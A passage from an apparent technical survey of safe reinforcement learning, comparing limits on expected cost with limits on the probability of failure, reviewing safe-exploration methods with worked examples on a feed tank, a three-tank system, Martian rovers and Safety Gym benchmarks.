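| Cost at each step, fixed limit | The cost stays within the limit with probability 1 | Special case of a changing limit |
| Cost at each step, changing limit | The cost stays within that step's limit with probability 1 | Covers the other two limits that hold with probability 1 |

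The survey lists more than twenty works on expected total cost but only four on the probability of entering any unsafe state. This probability is harder to handle directly, which helps explain why researchers so often use an average instead.

Wachi and colleagues think methods for the two most general formulations are promising, because limits on single steps are easier to handle than limits on totals. However, their transformations work only if the limits at each step can vary with the policy or the run. Suppose an episode has two steps and the budget allows one unsafe step. A policy that is unsafe only at the first step meets the budget, as does one that is unsafe only at the second. Fixed limits that permit both policies must allow each step to be unsafe, so they also permit a policy that is unsafe at both steps and exceeds the budget.

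For limits that hold with probability 1, the controller can solve this by tracking the remaining budget, as Sootla and colleagues' method does. For expected cost, the limit at each step is the *average* remaining budget over all runs of the policy. The controller cannot observe this average during a run, and it changes whenever the policy does. An algorithm designed for fixed limits at each step therefore cannot handle a budget on expected total cost without changes.

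### A budget strict enough for a probability

Paternain and colleagues start from a limit on risk. They replace the probability that the whole run is safe with the average share of safe steps, which a standard algorithm can use. A limit on this average alone is too weak, for the same reason as a separate constraint for each step. If 95 per cent of the feed tank's sixteen steps must be safe on average, the risk could still be as high as 0.8.

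They therefore tighten the requirement. For a run of $n$ steps, the average share of safe steps must be at least

$$1-\frac{\omega}{n}$$

which is the same as allowing at most $\omega$ unsafe steps per run. For the tank, with $\omega=0.05$, 99.7 per cent of steps must be safe. Every policy that meets this requirement has a risk of at most 0.05. Such a policy is sure to exist if some policy has a risk of at most $\omega/n$, or about 0.003, because even a run that is unsafe throughout adds only sixteen unsafe steps.

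The tightened limit excludes many acceptable policies. The sporadic policy has a risk of exactly 0.05, but it averages 2 unsafe steps per episode, which is forty times the budget. If its failures still lasted 40 steps, it would have to reduce its risk to 0.00125 to meet the budget.

With discounting, the budget has to be smaller still. Paternain and colleagues limit the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to $\omega\gamma^T$, which keeps the risk within $\omega$ up to step $T$ but guarantees nothing after that. For $\omega=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=300$, the limit is about 0.0025. This allows a 5 per cent risk for a policy that fails only at step 300, but only 0.25 per cent for one that fails at the start.

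The relaxed problem is an ordinary CMDP, so Lagrangian methods apply to it. In a simulated navigation task, Paternain and colleagues' algorithm adjusted the policy to the surroundings and the required level of safety without a hand-tuned safety weight.

### Charging only for the first violation

The looseness comes from counting every unsafe step, so another solution is to count only the first. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) does this for runs that never end. It adds a flag to the state that equals 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise, so the flag's expected undiscounted sum is the risk, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation. Rewards can still be discounted because the state also stores the current discount, which lets the policy change its trade-off between reward and risk over time.

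Cordiano and colleagues show that risk can be limited over unlimited time, even when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, if the disturbances die away as the process settles. Suppose the average squared distance from the target halves at every step, and the process starts a tenth of the way to the nearest limit. The probability of crossing the limit is then at most 0.01 at the start, and this bound halves with each step, so the total risk is at most 0.02. The result does not apply to the feed tank, because its inflow keeps fluctuating.

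If only the first violation counts toward the limit, the optimal policy ignores safety for the rest of the run after that violation. Cordiano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle with a probability of at least 0.9. Under this formulation, once the vehicle has touched the obstacle, touching it again does not count toward the limit. If later violations matter too, the designer can add a separate limit on the total number of unsafe steps.

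### Calculating the probability directly

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi limit the probability that a run's discounted total cost exceeds a budget, which is different from the probability that the run enters any unsafe state. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, the regular policy has a probability of 0 of exceeding the budget and the sporadic policy has a probability of 0.05, even though the regular policy is more likely to enter an unsafe state.

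Their method tracks the remaining budget $b$ along with the state. Let $q(x,b,t)$ be the probability of exceeding the budget from state $x$ at time $t$. If the policy takes action $u$ and the step uses up an amount $w$, then

$$q(x,b,t)=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,q(x',\,b-w,\,t+1)$$

At the end, $q$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose each remaining step has a 10 per cent chance of using up one unit of the budget, independently of the others. With two steps to go, the probability of exceeding the budget is 0.19 if no units are left and 0.01 if one unit is left. With three steps to go and one unit left, it is $0.1\times0.19+0.9\times0.01=0.028$.

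To keep the table finite, the program rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, and sets aside an allowance for costs in the distant future. These changes can only overstate the probability.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner samples the next state for every state-action pair. It then forms a set of distributions compatible with the samples and uses the worst one at each step of the recursion. With high probability, this gives an upper limit on $q$ that holds for all policies at once. Covering all policies matters because the learner uses the data to choose its policy. If it tested each policy separately, some dangerous policies might pass by chance, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of states.

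Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples needed for each state and action is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,m^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in return. The comparison policy must stay below the permitted probability by a margin $m$, even after rounding. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $m=0.005$, both terms are 4 million. They also prove that no method can solve the hardest problems of this kind with substantially fewer samples. So a limit on probability does not necessarily require much more data than learning a good policy does.

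However, the result bounds the number of samples needed, not the computing time. It assumes a *planning oracle*, a program that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the safety test. Finding the best deterministic policy under such a limit is NP-hard, so the oracle may be slow. The result also assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and a fixed limit on how many states can follow each action.

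Lu and Yi tested the direct method on a simulated electricity network with a battery. At most 15 per cent of runs could have a total overload above 0.3. A comparison method enforced this by limiting the average total overload to $0.15\times0.3=0.045$. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the direct method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The comparison method found no policy that it could certify with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the network, however, its best return was only 0.2 per cent lower than that of the direct method (4.455 against 4.464).

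### Learning from whole episodes

Tables of probabilities are not practical for a humanoid robot. Mestres and colleagues use *policy gradients* instead, which estimate from trial runs how small changes to a neural network would affect a quantity. For the probability that a run is safe, the gradient is

$$\nabla P(\text{safe})=E\Big[\mathbf 1(\text{safe})\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(u_t\mid x_t)\Big]$$

The learner makes the actions from safe runs more likely. It needs no model of the process, because changing the network does not change how the process responds to an action.

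Let $g$ be the amount by which the risk exceeds $\omega$, which is negative for a feasible policy. Each update chooses the change $\xi$ to the network that is closest to the best change for the reward, subject to

$$\alpha g+\nabla g^\top\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0$$

The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how cautious the update is. A policy with a risk well below $\omega$ can change in most directions. When the risk is exactly $\omega$, every change must be predicted to reduce it, and larger changes must reduce it more. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts within the limit stays within it or close to it, with high probability. How close depends on the number of runs and on systematic errors in the estimates.

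In experiments by Mestres and colleagues, learning tended to stall when they used the true probability. They suspect that the signal was too sparse. The robots also learned from short segments of 24 or 32 steps, while a full episode had 500 or 1,000, so a single batch seldom showed whether a whole episode was safe. They therefore used an average like that of Paternain and colleagues, with costs that also encouraged the robot to keep away from the limits.

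They combined it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. A simulated humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO and similar rewards. On the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty differed greatly between tasks. A small drone trained in simulation avoided approaching obstacles in a real arena, and the humanoid also performed its movements on real hardware.

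Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the conditions of their theorems. The number of runs was too small, the steps were too large, and they had no tight limits on the errors of their estimates. The discounting also matters more than one might expect. They prove that the average they used limits the risk to $\omega$ times

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{n\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{n-1}}$$

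for an episode of $n$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $n=500$, this factor is about 30. For the humanoid's permitted risk of 0.1, the guarantee is therefore a risk of at most 3, which is empty. The case for the method rests on the violations that Mestres and colleagues measured, which were much lower than the theory could guarantee.

### Watching the worst runs

A learner can get more information from each run by measuring how close the run came to failure. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate many spacecraft runs and record how far each one exceeds a limit, with negative numbers for runs that stay within it. They sort the results and penalise the policy if a chosen quantile is above zero. With 1,000 runs and a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the 950th result must be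 zero or less, so at most 50 runs may fail. Unlike a count of failures, the quantile also shows how much the policy has to improve.

The learner adjusts a path that a conventional optimiser has calculated, and learns how strongly to correct deviations from it. On a simulated transfer from Earth to Mars, the method met its probability limits and was competitive in fuel use with a recent method designed for normally distributed errors. Chaudhary and colleagues also applied it to uniformly distributed errors and to a rocket landing.

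They describe the guarantees as empirical. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.06 would still pass the 1,000-run test about one time in ten. A learner that tries many policies before its final one has many chances to pass by luck.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of episode costs with a reference distribution that the user considers safe. It avoids estimating rare failures directly because such estimates are unstable while the policy keeps changing. Before the comparison, it divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference specifies how many episodes may have no cost, how many may reach the budget, and how the rest should be distributed.

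Let $h(C)$ measure the harm of an episode with cost $C$. Their basic inequality is

$$E_{\text{policy}}[h(C)]\le E_{\text{reference}}[h(C)]+B\,D$$

where $D$ is the *Stein discrepancy*, a measure of how much the policy's costs differ from the reference, and $B$ is a constant that depends on $h$ and the reference. The program can estimate $D$ from sampled episodes without a formula for the policy's distribution. Suppose the permitted value is 0.05 and the reference contributes 0.02. If $BD$ is 0.02, the total is 0.04 and the learner may improve its reward. If $BD$ rises to 0.04, the total is 0.06, and the learner ignores the reward and reduces cost until the total is acceptable again.

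On simulated control tasks, SteinGate reduced both the number and the severity of violations during training, and its returns were competitive with those of other methods. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference distribution. If no policy can produce that distribution, the discrepancy stays large and the learner may keep reducing cost unnecessarily. Chemingui and colleagues accept this because they regard the reference as specifying what the user permits. Because costs are capped, the test also treats an episode slightly over budget like one far over it.

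### How many test episodes are enough

Whatever method produced the policy, the user can test it afterwards. If the true risk is 0.001, the probability of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $0.999^n$. To support a risk below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.999}\approx2{,}995$$

About 3,000 episodes without a failure are therefore enough. A simulator may complete them in minutes, but a plant that runs one batch a day would need more than eight years.

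Policies whose risk is below the limit often fail this test. A policy with a risk of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing all the episodes without a failure. Even a policy with a risk of 0.0001 fails the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure raises the required number of episodes to about 4,700.

The calculation assumes the test conditions match those in use and the policy was fixed before the test. If an engineer tests twenty policies that each have a risk of exactly 0.001, at least one will pass with a probability of 64 per cent. The engineer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes. Lu and Yi include such a final check in a version of their method that learns without a model, but their general formula requires more episodes than necessary when failures are rare. For a single limit of 0.001 and the same confidence, it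 can require 1.8 million episodes, even when the test allows no failures.

Averages are not always easier to test. In twenty episodes, the sporadic policy has a 36 per cent chance of taking no unsafe steps, and its estimated average cost would then be zero instead of 2.

### Choosing between an average and a probability

Which limit to use depends first on how harm grows with the number of unsafe steps. If each unsafe step adds about the same wear, a limit on the average number of such steps is appropriate. If the first unsafe step does the damage, the limit should be on the probability of any unsafe step. If damage occurs only after a certain number of unsafe steps, the limit should be on the probability of exceeding that number. Engineers can often tell which case applies from what they know about the equipment, without any reinforcement learning.

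If the user wants to limit the risk, a strict average budget may still be good enough. The user can check this by measuring the average number of unsafe steps in failed episodes. If it is close to 1, the budget leaves little of the permitted risk unused, and the user can choose from many more existing algorithms.

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is much larger than the chance of having any, the budget makes the policy more cautious than the user asked. The amount of reward lost to this caution varies from task to task. An engineer can measure it by training one policy with a cost for every unsafe step and another with a cost for only the first, both with a budget of 0.05. If both policies meet the limit in new test episodes and their returns are nearly equal, the cost for every unsafe step is preferable because it also discourages long violations.

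## Whether the learner can stay safe while it explores

Limiting the risk of the final policy does not limit the accidents that happen while a learner searches for it. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, for example, learns how dangerous an action is from runs that end in an error state.

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández adapted that algorithm to continuous actions and started it from a policy that did not fail. It learned to avoid crashes only after about 3,000 episodes on a simulated helicopter and about 6,000 on a pole-balancing task. In a business simulator, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the algorithm to learn the risk.

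*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. This may not be enough if the user accepts some risk. If the learner has a 0.05 chance of entering an error state in each of 1,000 training episodes, it will enter one in about 50 of them. To keep the chance of *any* error during training below 0.05, the average risk per episode must be about 0.00005. A guarantee for each policy, such as the one Mestres and colleagues give, is therefore much weaker than a guarantee for all of training.

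### What the learner must know in advance

Suppose two tanks have behaved identically at every valve setting tried so far. A new setting would improve the feed in one tank but jam the valve and cause a flood in the other. A learner with no other information cannot tell the tanks apart, so it must either risk a flood by trying the setting or give up a possible improvement by never trying it.

The learner needs some prior knowledge to explore safely. This may be a policy that engineers already trust, a rough model with a known limit on its error, or the assumption that similar states are about equally safe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the learner starts in a safe place, and say it is also impossible if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

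The alternative is to accept violations early on. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner may run unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability runs only safe ones afterwards. The bound on the length of this phase grows with $H^4|S|^2|A|$, for $H$ steps per episode, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. For the feed tank, with sixteen steps, 21 outflows and the level divided into 50 cells, this product is 3.4 billion. The real number of unsafe episodes may be far smaller, but a plant operator could not use such a large bound for planning.

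### Small changes to a safe controller

García and Fernández start from a baseline controller that is safe but performs poorly. Their algorithm first imitates this controller by storing pairs of states and actions. A state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. In known states the learner repeats the stored action, and in all other states the baseline controller chooses the action.

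The learner then adds a little random noise to the stored actions. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the baseline controls the process until the learner returns to a known state. The learner keeps new actions only from episodes whose return comes close to the best so far. The user sets the size of the noise, which determines how far the learner strays.

In the helicopter task, the baseline's average return was about −78,000 per episode. With moderate noise, the learner averaged about −36,000 and never crashed in ten training runs of 5,000 episodes each. More noise raised the average to about −15,000 but caused some crashes. The trade-off was worse in the car-parking task. At the noise level that produced the most reward, the learner averaged 79 collisions in 500 attempts, while at a level that caused no collisions, it hardly improved on the baseline.

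García and Fernández acknowledge that their method is completely safe only if the learner stops after imitating the baseline. Choosing the noise level is also dangerous, because they recommend raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. On a real helicopter, that search would cause crashes.

Familiarity is also an imperfect substitute for safety. In one test, the random disturbance to the car's steering was tripled after the imitation phase, with no exploration noise added. The car then hit the wall repeatedly, although the same policy had not caused any collisions before. The baseline must also be able to rescue the process from any unknown state the learner reaches, and no controller can do that for a tank at 0.74 when a surge begins.

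### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires the learner to have a policy that would return it to its starting point with at least a chosen probability if it were recalled at a random time. Finding out whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the paper uses a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently.

One of their examples shows why the average of the possible models is not good enough. A rover can climb at most one level at a time, and its only way back crosses a square of unknown height. One of the five possible heights blocks the way, so the true probability of return is 0.8. Under the average model, each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying always gets home, but in reality a path that is blocked on the first attempt stays blocked on every later one.

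Their condition corrects for this by subtracting a penalty from the return probability at each uncertain move. Here the penalty is $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$ per attempt. In the average model the rover needs 1.25 attempts, so the estimate becomes $1-1.25\times0.32=0.6$. This is lower than the true value of 0.8, so the condition keeps the rover safe but rules out some acceptable routes.

They simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, using height data from a satellite. The rover measured the heights around it for 15,000 steps, and the score is the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the map:

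| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without the requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so a safety constraint can help exploration when mistakes are permanent. But Turchetta and colleagues point out that the required probability applies to each round of planning, not the whole mission, so the risk can add up.

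Checking whether the learner can return is also the wrong test for some dangers. An overfull tank can drain to its normal level, so this test would not rule out a spill. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a set of safe states, which is what a tank would need.

### Enlarging a safe set

Turchetta and colleagues let the learner discover which states are safe without entering unsafe ones. They model a safety margin with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation shrinks near states where the learner has taken measurements. They also assume a known limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the margin can change with distance.

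Suppose a rover measures a safety margin of 0.5, give or take 0.1, and assumes the margin changes by at most 0.1 per metre. The margin there is at least 0.4, so every place within 4 metres is safe if the assumption holds. If more measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.02, the safe radius grows to 4.8 metres. But if the margin can actually change by 0.2 per metre, a place that the rover considers safe may be well below the limit.

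The learner may enter a new state only if it is safe, reachable from the current safe set, and has a safe route back. Among the states that might enlarge the set, the learner visits the one it is least certain about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure explores everything that can be reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy, without violating the safety constraint. Unlike a limit for each episode, this guarantee covers all of exploration.

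In a test of the method on a smaller piece of Martian terrain, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the safe area. Without the requirement of a safe route back, the rover got stuck. Without the safety limit, it tried to cross the edge of a crater. When it did not aim for states that could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored little.

Turchetta and colleagues used error bands of about 1.4 standard deviations, much narrower than the theorem requires. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives bands of several hundred standard deviations after 525 measurements, and the rover would hardly have moved with bands that wide. They also tuned the model to this terrain. The test therefore supports the three conditions for entering a state more than the stated probability.

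Gaussian processes also become slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however much data there is. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, this method found nearly three times as many safe states as one based on Gaussian processes, without a violation. It still needs a safe starting set and a known Lipschitz constant. Both methods assume that the learner knows where each action leads, which is reasonable for a rover on a map but not for a tank with a random inflow.

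### An emergency stop or a fallback policy

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi and colleagues, defines the *generalised safe exploration problem*. In this problem, the safety cost at each step must stay within a limit that can change, such as the remaining budget. The learner may not know the limit for a step until it reaches that step.

Their learner estimates each action's safety cost, with an error band around the estimate. It may take an action only if the top of the band is within the limit. If no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop, and the action that led there receives a penalty inversely proportional to the width of the band. Because the bands are wide early on, early stops, which may have been needless, bring only small penalties. The program recalculates old penalties as the estimates improve.

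On two simulated robot tasks, this method kept every training episode within its budget, while CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded theirs. Its final policies earned less reward, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to stops that cut exploration short.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that such a stop can in effect halt time in any state, which few real systems allow. Their method uses a cautious fallback policy instead. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback takes over at once.

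Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has already used 6. The program estimates that the action and the fallback will use another 3, and adds 2 for uncertainty about the process. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the learner must hand over control. When more data reduce the allowance for uncertainty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the learner may continue.

The learner trains in its own model of the process, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over. This encourages it to find policies that outperform the fallback without triggering it. Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's policy stays within the budget with high probability and that the learner approaches the best policy. They also tested the method on real hardware.

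The guarantee covers only the expected cost, and its proof requires a very large allowance for uncertainty. For a process with four state variables, costs of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by almost 6,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 to the predicted cost of a step that can cost at most 1. A learner with such an allowance would almost always hand over to the fallback, so a practical version needs a smaller allowance, and the evidence that it is safe has to come from tests.

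*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a set of policies that are safe from the start. As long as its error bands are right, the learner can choose one of these safe policies in every episode. But learning can end early if no safe policy meets the method's exploration requirement.

### Exploring with three tanks

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, applied these ideas to a process much like the feed tank. The team, from the engineering company ABB and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, simulated three connected water tanks, each with an adjustable outlet valve. A pump feeds the middle tank at a varying rate, and all three levels must stay between 45 and 87 per cent.

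The learner starts with a linear model of the tanks that is accurate near the normal operating point, and a linear controller that is stable there. A Gaussian process learns the difference between this model and the real behaviour, beginning with 200 measurements taken near steady state.

To decide which states are safe, Tonini and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$, which measures how far the levels $x$ are from the operating point. A state belongs to the *certified set* if some permitted valve setting $u$ satisfies

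$$\nabla V(x)^\top\big(Ax+Bu+\mu(x)\big)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla V(x)\|+\lambda V(x)\le 0$$

The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, where $Ax+Bu$ comes from the linear model and $\mu(x)$ is the learned correction. The second term allows for an error of $\beta$ standard deviations in that correction. The third requires $V$ to fall at a minimum rate. The levels must therefore move back towards the operating point even if the correction is off by that much. As the learner gathers data, the standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks and more states meet the condition.

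For a single tank with $V=x^2$, suppose the level is 0.2 above its target and the model predicts it will fall at a rate of 0.05. With $\beta=2.8$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the three terms are −0.02, 0.011 and 0.004, so the condition holds. If $\sigma$ were 0.02, the second term would double and the condition would fail. The controller would have to open the valve further, until the predicted rate of fall was at least 0.066.

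At each step, the controller solves a quadratic program. It looks for the valve settings closest to those of the linear controller, $u_{\text{lin}}$:

$$\min_{u,\;s\ge0}\;\|u-u_{\text{lin}}\|^2+\rho\,s$$

The left-hand side of the safety condition must be at most $s$, and the valves must stay within their range. The *slack* $s$ lets the program return an answer even when no valve setting satisfies the condition. Here $\rho$ is the penalty weight on slack, not the risk of a policy.

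Without the safety layer, the third tank's level fell below its range, to 44.8 per cent, after about 131 seconds. With it, no level left its range in five rounds of exploration lasting about 2,000 seconds. The dip was small, and the target at that moment was only 45.2 per cent, so the comparison shows that the layer helps near a limit. The 2,000 seconds are a weak test of rare failures because the levels change so slowly that neighbouring seconds are almost the same trial.

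### Testing the three-tank guarantee

Tonini and colleagues' theorem covers only states where the program has a solution with zero slack. Even in those states, the optimal solution may use slack if the penalty on it is too low. Suppose the controller has to change a valve by 0.5 to satisfy the condition, and each unit of change reduces the left-hand side by 1. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of slack, the optimal solution changes the valve by only 0.2 and leaves a slack of 0.3. The slack is zero only if the penalty is 1 or more. Tonini and colleagues do not report how much slack their controller used, so it is unclear how often the guarantee applied.

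A fall in $V$ also does not guarantee that each level stays within its limits. Suppose two tanks are both 9 points above target, with limits at 10, and $V$ is the sum of the squared deviations. If the levels move to 10.5 and 5, $V$ falls from 162 to 135, yet the first tank is over its limit. To rule this out, the certified set has to be a complete region of the form $V\le c$ that lies inside the limits. The study's initial set, as reported, does not meet this requirement because it reaches down to 0.114 metres in the third tank, below the minimum of 0.12 metres given in the study's list of parameters.

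The guarantee also needs an error band that contains the truth as often as it should. This depends on the *kernel*, the part of a Gaussian process that determines how smooth it expects the unknown function to be. Tonini and colleagues measured how often bands meant to cover 95 per cent of cases did so, both for the tanks and for a simpler process with two variables:

| Kernel | Two-variable process | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
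|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RBF (very smooth) | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn 5/2 (less smooth) | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Matérn 3/2 (roughest) | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The roughest kernel was the worst of the three on the simple process but covered nearly every case on the tanks, so a good result on one process does not show that a kernel can be trusted on another. Smaller errors do not guarantee better coverage either. On the simple process, the RBF kernel had smaller errors than Matérn 5/2, but its bands contained the true value less than half as often. Widening the RBF band from 1.96 standard deviations to the 2.8 used for the tanks would not fix this, because coverage would rise only from 34 to about 47 per cent if the errors are roughly normal.

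In the exploration test on the simple process, coverage was 37 per cent in the first three rounds and 100 per cent in the other nine. There were no violations in any round, and the certified set grew by 28 per cent. The process therefore stayed safe in the first three rounds even though a main assumption of the guarantee was false. The stable linear controller or the distance from the limits may have prevented violations.

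Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on calibration, and suggest checking coverage regularly and widening the bands where necessary. But the check must use data the learner already has, while the danger lies in states it has not yet visited. They also note that the guarantee applies to each step separately and does not account for risk that builds up over a run.

The exact Gaussian process was also too slow. It took 66.5 seconds per prediction, and the controller has to act every second. An approximate version took about 0.03 seconds and covered around 94 per cent of cases on average, but only 83 per cent for the second tank.

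### Learning in a simulator or from records

An engineer can avoid dangerous exploration by training the policy in a simulator and leaving it unchanged once it runs the plant. The learner can then fail in simulation as often as it needs to, but engineers have to build the simulator and allow for its errors. If they can bound the gap between simulator and reality, they can use the method Wendl and colleagues describe, which requires the policy to be safe for every process within that bound. For example, if the simulated feed tank's level may be wrong by 0.01 per step, the highest safe level at the start of a four-step surge falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

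Learning from records of past operation adds no new danger, and the plant may already have years of them. But operators usually keep a process near its normal state, so the records contain little about what happens close to the limits. A careful method penalises the learner for leaving the conditions the records cover. This keeps the new policy close to existing practice, so the learner will not find much better behaviour if it lies outside those conditions.

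Exploration in the plant can correct the simulator's errors and fill gaps in the records. But the engineer needs a safe starting point, has to trust error bands in states nobody has tested, and must accept that an accident is still possible. The approaches can be combined, since a simulator or old records can supply the fallback policy from which safe exploration begins.

The value of exploration depends on how much a policy trained elsewhere can still improve. Researchers could measure this with a detailed simulator standing in for the plant. They would train policies on a simpler simulator and records of cautious operation, then keep some fixed and let the others continue learning through safe exploration in the detailed simulator. They would vary the mismatch between the two simulators and count every violation, including those during tuning by engineers. Exploration would be justified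 where it raised the return considerably without adding violations, or where only the fixed policies broke the limits.

Engineers can first run a plant's existing controller and check whether the simulator's errors stay within the assumed bound. If they do, and the cautious policy earns nearly as much in the simulator as the best policy there, exploring in the plant is probably not worth the danger.

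## How the methods compare on simulated benchmark tasks

Researchers compare safe learning methods mostly in simulation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the pattern in 2019 with Safety Gym, a collection of tasks in which a robot earns rewards for doing a job and incurs safety costs for unsafe behavior. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium (2023), keeps these tasks and adds others, such as making a robot run without exceeding a speed limit.

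### What the tasks measure

In the Goal task, a robot drives to one goal after another across a floor with circular hazards. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, use a typical version with 1,000 steps per episode and eight hazards. The reward at each step is the distance by which the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 if it gets there. The safety cost is

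$$c_t=\mathbf 1\Big(\min_i\|p_t-h_i\|<r_h\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position, $h_i$ the centre of hazard $i$ and $r_h$ the radius of the hazards. Each step inside a hazard costs 1, so the usual budget of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5 per cent of an average episode there.

In the Push task the robot has to move a box to a goal, and in the Circle task it has to drive fast around a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The velocity tasks add a cost for every step above a speed limit. Danger depends on the state in all of these tasks, but some resemble the tank more closely than others. A speed limit is a threshold on one number, like the tank's level limit, but running faster also earns more reward, whereas the tank's reward does not depend on its level.

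The closest match is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster set of benchmark tasks. In the easiest version of its Circle task, the robot incurs a cost whenever one coordinate of its position is outside the range from −1.125 to 1.125, much as the tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. In another task, a humanoid robot walks under a low ceiling, so its height has an upper limit. Lim and Yoo test a four-legged robot whose height has a lower limit.

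A robot among fixed hazards can usually stay safe by standing still, but a tank keeps filling if the controller does nothing, and its inflow varies at random at every step. In the benchmarks, chance mainly determines where the goals and hazards are and which actions a stochastic policy takes. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a method will keep enough room in a tank for a surge.

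### The 2019 ranking and its reversal

In the first comparison on Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian methods met the cost budget more reliably than constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The finding is somewhat more credible because one of those colleagues, Achiam, had led the development of CPO.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, found nearly the opposite order with a budget of 0 instead of 25. They argue that a positive budget makes no sense when a single violation is catastrophic. They compared their own method with ten existing ones on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million training steps and five training runs per method. Their main safety measure is the share of episodes with no safety cost.

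Depending on the task, CPO completed 77 to 100 per cent of episodes safely, and the Lagrangian version of PPO completed 45 to 86 per cent. CPO was safer than Lagrangian PPO on all seven tasks, and safer on six of them than the Lagrangian version of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which CPO builds on. But CPO's average return was negative on five tasks. In videos of a car that had to reach goals among hazards, CPO's policy avoided the whole area where the goals were.

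The zero budget explains much of this. Safety costs cannot be negative, so a Lagrangian method can never get below the budget, and its multiplier on safety cost can only rise. The result then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. With this budget, much of CPO's training consists of updates that ignore the reward.

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how this can trap a learner in a poor policy. A robot stands at a doorway, and the room beyond contains a reward and a hazard. The best policy is to go in and avoid the hazard. But as long as the robot might still touch the hazard, going in more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. If the robot enters half the time at first, it can never earn more than half of the best return.

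### Asking for part of the possible improvement

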